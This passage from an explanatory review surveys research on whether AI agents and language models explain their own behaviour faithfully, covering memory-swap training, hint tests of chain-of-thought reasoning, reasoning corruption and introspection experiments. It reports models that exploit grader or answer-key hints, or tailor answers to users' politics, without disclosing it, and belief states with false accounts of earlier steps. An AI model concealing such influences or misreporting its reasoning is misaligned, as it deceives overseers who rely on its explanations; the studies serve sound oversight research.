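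The result is a self-model, a description of a system that the system itself learns to produce. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) recounts earlier work in robotics, where some robots learn to predict how their own bodies move and use these predictions to plan or to recover from damage. A CST agent's self-model describes the agent's beliefs about where things are.

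The last step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. Bush and colleagues tested a Sokoban agent's plans by intervention without any such path, and without changing the agent's training, by adding a probe's weights directly to its activations. The advantage of CST is that a user can intervene by editing a readable message, without access to activations.

### Why a path back is not enough

As before, the agent's memory is *m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *m*ₜ), where *x* is the observation, and its policy is πₜ = *h*(*m*ₜ). The decoder *g* computes *q*(*z*ₜ), a probability for each possible message, from *m*ₜ. Software then draws the message *z*ₜ at random according to those probabilities. An ordinary decoder stops there. A re-routed decoder attaches the message to the next observation:

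*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*([*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ], *m*ₜ)

The message can now affect the policy, but *f* also receives *m*ₜ, from which the decoder produced the message. Suppose the memory records that a duck called a "dax" is in the red room, and the message is "The dax is in the red room." The message adds nothing to what *f* already receives. The random draw also makes the message less reliable than the memory. If the decoder gives the red room a probability of 90 per cent, one message in ten will name a different room. A version of *f* that ignores the messages will earn at least as much reward as one that uses them, so training does not favour using them.

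Roy and colleagues describe this as a failure of communication. They borrow the term "inner speech" from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and point out that the speaker and the listener are the same internal state, so the message contains no new information. Similarly, a shopper who writes "buy milk" learns nothing from the note until they have forgotten what it says.

### Restoring an earlier memory

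CST creates the forgetting artificially. At time *t*, software replaces the current memory *m*ₜ with *m*ₛ, the agent's own memory from an earlier time *s* in the same episode. It keeps the current message and the next observation:

*m̃*ₜ₊₁ = *f*([*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ], *m*ₛ) and π̃ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*m̃*ₜ₊₁)

The tilde marks whatever results from the swap. If the agent found the dax between *s* and *t*, the restored memory doesn't include its location, but the message does. An agent that ignores the message has to search for the dax again.

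Training also needs a definition of success after a swap, and Roy and colleagues tried three. In the simplest, CST-RL, the agent continues its task with the restored memory, and ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) favours whatever use of the message brings the most reward. This method is easy to program. If *s* is always the start of the episode, it amounts to occasionally erasing the whole memory. However, CST-RL requires extra experience, because the agent has to act out what follows each swap.

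CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, trains the agent to recover the memory it would have had without the swap. It adds the squared distance between the two memories to the quantity that training minimises:

*L*ᴍʀ = ‖*m̃*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ₊₁‖²

CST-PD, for policy distillation, compares behaviour instead:

*L*ᴘᴅ = Σ γ(*k*) · KL(πₜ₊ₖ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ₖ), summed over the steps *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on after the swap

Here γ(*k*) is the weight given to each later step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an agent that can only turn left or right normally turns left with probability 0.9. If that probability is still 0.9 after the swap, KL is 0. If it falls to 0.5, KL is 0.37, and if it falls to 0.1, KL is 1.76.

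Software can calculate both terms from recordings of the agent's ordinary training, so the agent never has to act with the wrong memory. Any two moments in an episode can serve as *s* and *t*, so an episode of 5,000 steps provides about 12.5 million pairs. Interchange intervention training makes similar swaps, but its target is a designer's program, while CST-MR and CST-PD use the agent's own memory or behaviour.

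The choice of target affects what the messages are likely to convey. Suppose an agent has a pointless habit of avoiding the green room. Revealing this habit in a message earns no reward, so CST-RL gives the agent no incentive to do it. CST-PD, by contrast, trains the agent to behave after a swap as it would have without one, which includes avoiding the green room. Roy and colleagues therefore regard CST-PD as aimed more directly at faithfulness. They caution that CST-RL may have done well because accurate messages and high rewards went together in their task, which won't always be the case.

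### Looking for ducks

The task, DaxDucks, takes place in a 3D building with a middle room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room has a duck in its centre. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four names, "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent sees the building in first person and can read a duck's name only by entering the duck's room and centring its view on the duck.

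In a typical trial, the agent starts in the middle room, facing a random direction, and receives the instruction "Collect a gavagai." Suppose it came across the gavagai in the red room a few trials ago. If its memory and decoder are working well, the message now places the gavagai in the red room. The agent goes there, turns towards the duck and receives the text "This is a gavagai." It then walks into the duck, which earns a reward and ends the trial. Walking into the wrong duck also ends the trial but earns no reward. In either case, the agent then reappears in the middle room with a new instruction.

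Between trials, there is a 10 per cent chance that the software shuffles the ducks' names. If the agent returns to the red room and finds a kleeg, an accurate decoder should stop placing the gavagai there and divide the probability among the other three rooms. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, however many trials that includes. The agent has to keep track of where the ducks are to earn the most reward, so the experimenters have a specific belief to test.

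Roy and colleagues tried two kinds of message. A "one-hot" message is a table that assigns a room to each of the four names, with a 1 for the chosen room and a 0 for every other. A sentence message, such as "The gavagai is in the red room", covers only the duck in the current instruction. They trained the decoder on the ducks' true locations, which the simulator supplied.

For simplicity, the experiments always reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, before the agent had seen anything. In CST-RL, each step had a 3 per cent chance of a reset, or about one reset every 33 steps. CST-MR simulated a reset at every step of the recordings. CST-PD divided the recordings into blocks that also averaged about 33 steps, then compared the two policies until the end of each block, weighting every step equally.

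The agent was a standard design with a 512-unit memory module. Each training run used 4,096 copies of the agent in parallel and took 12 to 48 hours. Roy and colleagues report that all the agents earned similarly high rewards, about 200 per episode at best, but that CST-MR could disrupt learning when the messages were sentences.

### What the tests found

To measure correlational faithfulness, Roy and colleagues let the agents run without interference. For every moment an agent spent in the middle room, they noted which room it entered next and looked up the probability the decoder had assigned to the requested duck being there. If the decoder gave the red room 0.85 and the agent went there, that moment scored 0.85, even if the duck was somewhere else. For sentences, they calculated the decoder's probability of producing each of the four possible ones and rescaled the results to add up to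 1.

To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers reset the agent's memory at the start of each trial and inserted a message that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room. The score was the probability that the agent went to that room next. An agent that ignored the message would still go there about a quarter of the time, since there are four outer rooms.

The experiments used five to ten trained agents per method. On correlational faithfulness, the CST agents did about as well as those with ordinary or re-routed decoders, so this test would not have revealed any advantage for CST. On causal faithfulness, the ordinary decoder did no better than chance, and the re-routed decoder did only slightly better, a gain that the paper calls "relatively tiny" in one place and unmeasurable in another. With one-hot messages, all three kinds of CST substantially improved causal faithfulness.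 The re-routed decoder had the same path from message to memory as the CST agents, so the improvement must have come from training with memory swaps.

Results with sentences were weaker. CST-RL still produced a large gain and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted learning or failed to make the messages effective. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because each one covers one duck instead of four. After a reset, a sentence gives the agent the location it needs now, but when the next instruction names a different duck, the agent has to search for it. This may be especially harmful to CST-MR, which tries to restore the entire memory from a message about one duck. Roy and colleagues add that CST-MR may not suit agents whose memories are very large or vary in length.

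A further experiment tested whether people could direct the agent by editing the same messages that explain it. The software shuffled the names before every trial, which made the agent's memories of earlier trials useless. An agent that searches the rooms in random order visits two and a half of them on average to find the right duck. The experimenters then inserted messages with the true locations and compared the agent's reward with what it earned without help, both when the names changed every trial and when they never changed. CST agents could use the inserted information to find ducks, and CST-RL agents did so best.

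The messages give only part of an answer to "Why did you do that?". "The gavagai is in the red room" explains a trip to the red room only if the listener knows that the agent is looking for a gavagai. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a complete answer might include the agent's goals, plans and model of the world, and they expect CST to extend to these with suitable training data. Such data may be hard to get, because a simulator can supply a duck's true location at every step but not a network's plan. Roy and colleagues also leave open how reliable the messages would be with few labels, or in situations where the decoder had no labels to learn from.

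### What the memory reset leaves untested

The causal test changes the message and the memory at once. This would matter, for example, for an agent that goes to the room stored in memory and uses the message only if the memory is blank.

| Memory | Message | Room visited |
|---|---|---|
| Gavagai in the red room | Gavagai in the red room | Red |
| Gavagai in the red room | Edited to the blue room | Red |
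| Erased | Edited to the blue room | Blue |

This agent would score perfectly on both tests. It goes where its messages indicate when nobody interferes, and it follows an edited message after a reset. But while its memory is intact, changing the message has no effect, just as with the delivery robot's disconnected screen. The DaxDucks results can't distinguish this agent from one that always relies on its messages.

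Roy and colleagues come close to saying this. One limitation they list of always returning to the start of the episode is that an effective intervention on the message requires resetting the memory. This weakens one of the main attractions of causal faithfulness, that anyone could check an explanation while the agent was working. To check a delivery robot's stated reason for a turn, a technician would first have to erase the robot's memory of the parcel's destination and the corridors it had already tried. If the robot then followed the edited message, the technician would know that it can act on such messages, but not that the original message had influenced the original turn.

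CST still has an advantage over an ordinary decoder, especially in the CST-PD version, because the message has to contain enough information for an agent with a blank memory to behave as the real agent would have. The robot that followed the lobby lights while its decoder reported trolleys would turn right on an afternoon with a trolley but no lights. A copy with a blank memory and the message "trolley on the right" couldn't know about the lights, so it would probably turn left, as it had learned to do on other days. CST-PD would penalise the difference, but only if the training data included such afternoons.

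Restoring memories from the middle of an episode might solve more of the problem. Suppose the software restores a memory from before a shuffle, in which the gavagai is in the red room, while the current message places it in the blue room. The message is more recent and therefore more likely to be right. An agent trained on many such conflicts might learn to trust messages over memories, and it might then follow an edited message during normal operation too. Roy and colleagues recommend this more general version because, in a complex environment, no short message can include everything the agent needs, so the agent must learn to combine the message with what is already in memory. They did not test it.

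### Agents that need their summaries all the time

Another solution is to build forgetting permanently into the agent. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a detailed record of at most 32 recent steps and a fixed-size summary of everything earlier. Whenever the record fills up, the network writes a new summary from the old summary and the record, then deletes the record. In one task, the agent repeatedly has to find a hidden key and a door in a dark room, so remembering their locations helps.

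Clearing the summary, or blocking the policy's access to it, removed its benefit. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with the summary from another task, the agent's behaviour shifted towards what that task required. Since the agent routinely discards its detailed records, these results are better evidence of reliance in normal operation than the DaxDucks tests provide. However, the summary is four lists of 256 numbers. Linear probes can recover some facts about the task from it, but a person can't read it, so it isn't an explanation.

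*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) has a language model maintain a written "belief state", a summary that people can read. At each step, the model updates this summary based on its last action and the result, then chooses its next action using only the updated summary and the task instructions. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, the belief state might list the letters the model has ruled out.

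Without special training, three language models did worse in many settings when they relied on their belief states than when they could see the full history. Their success rates fell by up to 50 per cent for DeepSeek V3, 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The belief states often had omissions or mistakes, such as the false assumption that a secret code could not repeat a digit, and these persisted into later steps. Some included false accounts of earlier guesses.

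Lidayan and colleagues reduced the loss in performance by training a smaller model with rewards for accurate belief states as well as for success. In a game where the model guesses a three-character code, it averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 without the extra reward and 9.7 for a model that saw the full history. In a programming task, its code passed 47.9 per cent of tests, compared with 45.5 per cent without the extra reward and 51.9 per cent with the full history.

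The agent's only information about earlier steps is the text of its belief state, so any action that depends on the past must depend on that text. But the text may contain ten facts when the model used only one, and a reader can't tell which. Lidayan and colleagues measured performance and memory use, but note that they did not examine in detail how training the belief states affects which actions the agent chooses.

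Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained language models to write out their reasoning about a question and then answer from that reasoning alone, without access to the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 57.1 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for a similarly trained model that could still see the question. The gap was larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (55.5 against 68.7 per cent), but accuracy was slightly higher without the question on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (79.9 against 78.6 per cent). Damaging the written reasoning generally reduced the probability of the correct answer more in the models that could not see the question.

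Viteri and colleagues also considered whether the reasoning might contain a private code, in which case the text would affect the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. They gave one model's reasoning to other models, including the much older GPT-2, and found that it helped them too, which makes a private code unlikely. One-hot CST messages leave little room for a code because each one is a choice of rooms, and the agent never receives the decoder's exact probabilities. Withholding those probabilities also rules out the kind of leakage that affected concept bottlenecks with unrounded scores.

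Other agents use language internally without this strict dependence. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) cites CST as an example of an agent with inner speech, and its own agents write themselves general rules that guide their later learning. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), the policy receives the agent's observation along with generated inner speech in numerical form. As with the re-routed decoder, the policy may not rely on this extra input.

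Researchers also continue to explain agents from outside. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a causal graph that connects readable variables to a trained agent's behaviour. Experts must choose the variables, and the paper reports that hundreds of them would be difficult to handle. CST also needs someone to decide what the messages will be about, but it lets the agent act on them.

### Explanations made true by training

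CST can make an explanation accurate by changing the agent. Suppose engineers use CST-RL with messages about trolleys to train the robot that follows the lobby lights. The robot often has to choose a corridor with no memory of the lights, so it learns to respond to the trolley messages. If it also comes to rely on them in normal operation, its explanation "because there was a trolley on the right" will change from false to true. The engineers will have a better robot, but they may never find out that the old one was following the lights.

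Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. A developer building a new agent may be happy with one that acts for reasons people can read. An investigator who wants to know why a robot hit somebody last week needs an account of the robot as it was then, and retraining it could destroy the evidence.

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) showed that learning a self-model can change a network. They trained networks to classify images or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised *w*꜀*L*꜀ + *w*ₛ*L*ₛ, where *L*꜀ is the classification error, *L*ₛ is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual activations, and *w*꜀ and *w*ₛ set the relative importance of the two terms. Training could reduce *L*ₛ by improving the predictions or by making the activations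 easier to predict.

The networks became simpler, as measured by the spread of the parameters in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Accuracy at classifying handwritten digits barely changed in most cases, but small networks learned the digits badly when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

CST-MR and CST-PD are similar in that each compares two things the agent computes. Unless developers block the gradient, training can bring the two policies together by changing what the agent does after a reset or what it does normally. Roy and colleagues suggest limiting this effect by training only the memory update *f*, or by adding CST to an agent that has already learned its task. However, *f* also updates the memory during normal operation, so changing it can still change ordinary behaviour. Similar rewards don't rule this out, since two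 agents can find the same number of ducks in different ways. Directly comparing the agents' choices with and without CST would be more informative.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change in language models in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model to state whether its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint from the user, were removed. They based the correct explanations on the model's behaviour before training, but training changed that behaviour somewhat. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of people's stories and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

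This happened only when training also included a term that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that term, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. With it, the explanations became more accurate about the trained model than about the model that had supplied the labels. A user of the trained model would want this, but it would not help someone trying to understand the original.

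Labels can also teach a system to give the right reason even when that reason was not its own. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness raised the share of a model's stated reasons that matched the labels from 37.8 to 47.4 per cent. But probes of the model's activations suggested that it constructed the reason while writing out its reasoning, rather than reading it from an earlier internal state. The paper therefore does not treat the improvement as evidence of faithfulness.

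A CST decoder runs a similar risk because its labels are the ducks' true locations rather than the locations the policy acts on. If the memory contained both an outdated location that the policy used and a newer one that it ignored, the decoder would learn to report the newer one. Roy and colleagues' correlational test would reveal the mismatch because it scores messages against the room the agent enters.

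## Language models asked to explain themselves without special training

The simplest way to find out why a language model did something is to ask it. A user types "Why did you choose B?" and gets a reply in ordinary words, or in a table or diagram if the question calls for one. Asking requires no labels, second model or retraining, and it works the same way on a model of any size. It therefore does well on flexibility, scalability and minimal interference, and the replies are grounded as long as the user understands the words. Faithfulness is the difficult criterion, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, much as the Frogger generator did for moves it had no information about.

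### Reasons given after the answer and before it

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. If it answers "B" and the user then asks why, its explanation comes too late to affect that choice. The explanation may still be accurate, because the network can draw on activations it computed earlier in the conversation. But rewriting the whole explanation would not change the answer, just as editing the message on the delivery robot's screen did not change its turn.

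Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning. But the model also has access to the question, just as the agent with the re-routed decoder still had its memory, so it may compute an answer from the question alone and write reasoning that leads to that answer.

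The two kinds of explanation can also conflict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models disclose the influence of sentences planted in their reasoning, such as one advising the model to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name. The planted sentences affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

### The hint test

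Researchers most often test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and the model switches to A. The hint is the only difference between the two questions, so it presumably caused the switch. If the written reasoning contains a chemical argument for A but no mention of the professor, it leaves out the deciding factor.

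The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 30 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, the score is 40 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. They found that these features changed models' answers but did not appear in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

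Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | What the model reads | Hint acknowledged |
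|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than they acknowledged social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

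The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. These studies usually use another language model as the judge. When Young instead used a combination of keyword matching and a panel of three models, the overall score rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that a single score of this kind is not an objective property of a model.

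People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 hint-influenced responses for words that referred to the hint. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of responses, and in the answer but not the reasoning in 0.5 per cent.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

A language model working as an agent may pick up a hint from an email or a web page instead of the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model receives evidence of the user's politics in either the user's message or a tool result. The evidence may be a plain summary or raw material,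 such as a browsing history, from which the model must infer the user's politics.

The researchers looked for answers that took the user's side and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking for a mention of the user's politics, since the reasoning can include one without stating a decision to act on it. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence of the user's politics came from a tool than when it came from the user. They also did so less often when the evidence was raw material than when it was a summary. The share of all responses that took the user's side without a stated decision to do so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results.

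Some of this difference may reflect coincidence rather than concealment. Answers matched the preference in only 43 to 58 per cent of cases, and each topic had two sides, so some matches could have occurred by chance. If tool results influenced the models less, more of those matches would be coincidences, and in those cases the model would have no decision to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by excluding scenarios in which the model took a firm position without any evidence of the user's politics.

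Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. Telling them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common for user messages.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how much each answer was tailored. It rated a response that had adopted the preference above one that had not 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by one or two percentage points when the evidence came from the user, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

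### When an omission counts as unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as false ones. A network's computation is spread over many activations, so an explanation of a few sentences cannot include every influence on it.

Their first argument comes from sampling the same model repeatedly. With the professor hint, a small Gemma model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 influenced responses. Two other small models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks. The Gemma result suggests that the model can report the hint's influence but often leaves it out, so a user who reads only one response may not learn of it.

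In their second argument, they separate two ways a hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and reasoning *c*. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning the model writes after seeing the hint.

Direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Here, more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three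 sets of questions.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. However, the judge used to identify reasoning that mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The omission may not matter to someone checking a calculation, who may need only the steps that led to the result. But someone who asks why a model changed its diagnosis needs to know about the professor, because the diagnosis would have been different without the professor. The hint test measures whether the reasoning includes that fact. It works only for causes that researchers have planted, while the CHIVE experiments, described later, examine behaviour that has no planted cause.

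### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which is close to Roy and colleagues' test of causal faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts that they took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. But these results came from one family of models, and a large model may be able to answer an easy question without written reasoning.

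Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided easy questions by keeping only cases where the reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The answer often settled abruptly, from one sentence to the next, well before the reasoning ended. Gemma 4 typically reached its final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, depending on the questions, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

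They then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the settling point, 61 per cent of answers survived, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The early reasoning therefore affected the answer much more than the later text, in which the model often expresses doubt and rechecks its work. A reader could mistake that later text for the deliberation that decided the answer.

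The comparison is somewhat uneven. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the early part of the reasoning, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to correct the errors. When they corrupted the later part, the model could still read the sound early reasoning.

A test like this can also mislead about what the model used. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading finished reasoning mostly follows an explicit statement such as "the answer is 12" and pays less attention to the steps. If so, corrupting the steps might not change the answer, even though the model needed them to work out the 12. An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models, especially larger ones, sometimes answered correctly after reading corrupted reasoning, even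 when the researchers had removed the question so that the models could not start over.

### Privileged access and the temperature test

These tests compare a model's words with its behaviour. A model may also be able to observe its own internal state, in which case asking it could reveal things that an outsider would struggle to find. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make this privileged access a requirement for introspection. Under their definition, a model introspects if it obtains information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

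Comşa and Shanahan had proposed a looser definition, which requires only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. In response, Song and colleagues compare meeting this definition to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

Their experiment concerns a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. The network gives each possible token a score *z*, and software chooses token *i* with probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has probability 0.98 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

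The researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting, so they seemed to be judging by the sentence's style.

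A second experiment gave each model sentences that it or another model had written, along with a description of the original request, and asked it to judge the writer's temperature. Models were no better at judging their own temperature straight after writing a sentence than other models were at judging it from the text, and neither did better than chance. The experiment found no privileged access, but temperature is a hard case because the software applies it after the network has computed the scores, so the network never receives the setting as an input. A model that fails this test might still be able to report something in its activations.

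### Adding a concept to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) directly tested models' reports about their own activations. The method, concept injection, puts a known concept into a model's activations, so the researcher knows what a correct report should contain.

To find the activations for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The result, a list of numbers *v*, roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. During the reply, software added α*v* to the activations *m* at one layer, where α sets the strength.

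A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

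The model often failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones could make it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After "ocean" was injected, the model denied any injected thought in one reply and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

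The successes are still hard to dismiss as guesses. Lindsey checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes, and found no such increase on unrelated yes-or-no questions. However, the injection may merely make the text of the prompt seem unusual to the model, which then reports an anomaly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald replicated the effect in open models and investigated this shallower explanation.

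Concept injection provides causal evidence that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, which the temperature test did not find. It is weaker evidence of privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense. An outsider who reads only the prompt could not know about the injection, but one with access to the activations could train a linear probe that takes very little compute to run and might well detect the concept more than 20 per cent of the time. Models might also get better at self-report with practice, and some researchers now train them to report on themselves, including on the effects of hints.

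Even a successful reply mixes confirmed and unconfirmed statements. In one, the model correctly named constellations as the injected concept, then added that it was picturing Orion and the Big Dipper. The experiment confirms only the injected concept. Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated, and the model stated them as confidently as it named the concept.

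## Language models trained to describe their own computations

Language models often describe their own workings incorrectly, but researchers can train them to do better if they have correct answers to teach. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got these answers from interpretability procedures, which are methods for finding out what a network's activations represent or do. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to state the answers in words.

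The trained copies did far better than untrained models. In most tests, a copy of the model being explained also did better than an unrelated model given the same training. Li and colleagues see this advantage as evidence of privileged access. Their critics attribute it more simply to the copy working with the same kind of activations as the original.

### How the training works

The target is the model being explained, and the explainer is the model that learns to describe the target's computations. Researchers choose a question *q* about the target and run an interpretability procedure on it to get the answer *E*. They then train the explainer to produce *E* when given *q*, while keeping the target frozen. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(*E* | *q*), where *p* is the probability the explainer assigns to *E* given *q*. For a single example, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as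 the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

An explainer is a whole language model, so it can answer in a phrase or a sentence, whereas a linear probe learns to report one fact. Li and colleagues trained explainers on three kinds of question, each with its own procedure and training data: what a feature of the target model represents, how swapping one of the target's activations changes its output, and how removing part of the input changes its output.

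### Describing features

A single activation rarely has one clear meaning. It might rise for legal documents, French text and recipes alike. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, which tend to be easier to interpret. Each feature has a direction *d*, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the layer's own list, and a strength *z*, which changes with every token. The autoencoder learns directions and strengths for which

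*m* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

with almost all the strengths at zero. For the token "Paris", for example, the activations *m* might be roughly three parts of a "city names" direction and one part of a "France" direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, give the standard training objective as the average of ‖*m* − *m̂*‖² + λΣ|*z*ᵢ|, where *m̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *m*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

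The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Li and colleagues used existing autoencoders that describe each layer with about 131,000 features. That is too many to label by hand, so they took labels from Neuronpedia, an online database. A language model had generated each label by describing what the texts that activated the feature had in common. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labeled "city names".

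Software asks the explainer about a feature by inserting the feature's direction into the prompt in place of a word. The prompt might be "What does … mean at layer 9?", with the direction in the gap. This works because a language model turns every token into a list of numbers before its first layer, and a direction is also a list of numbers. For two explainers, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers trained an extra step that converts the target's numbers into the explainer's.

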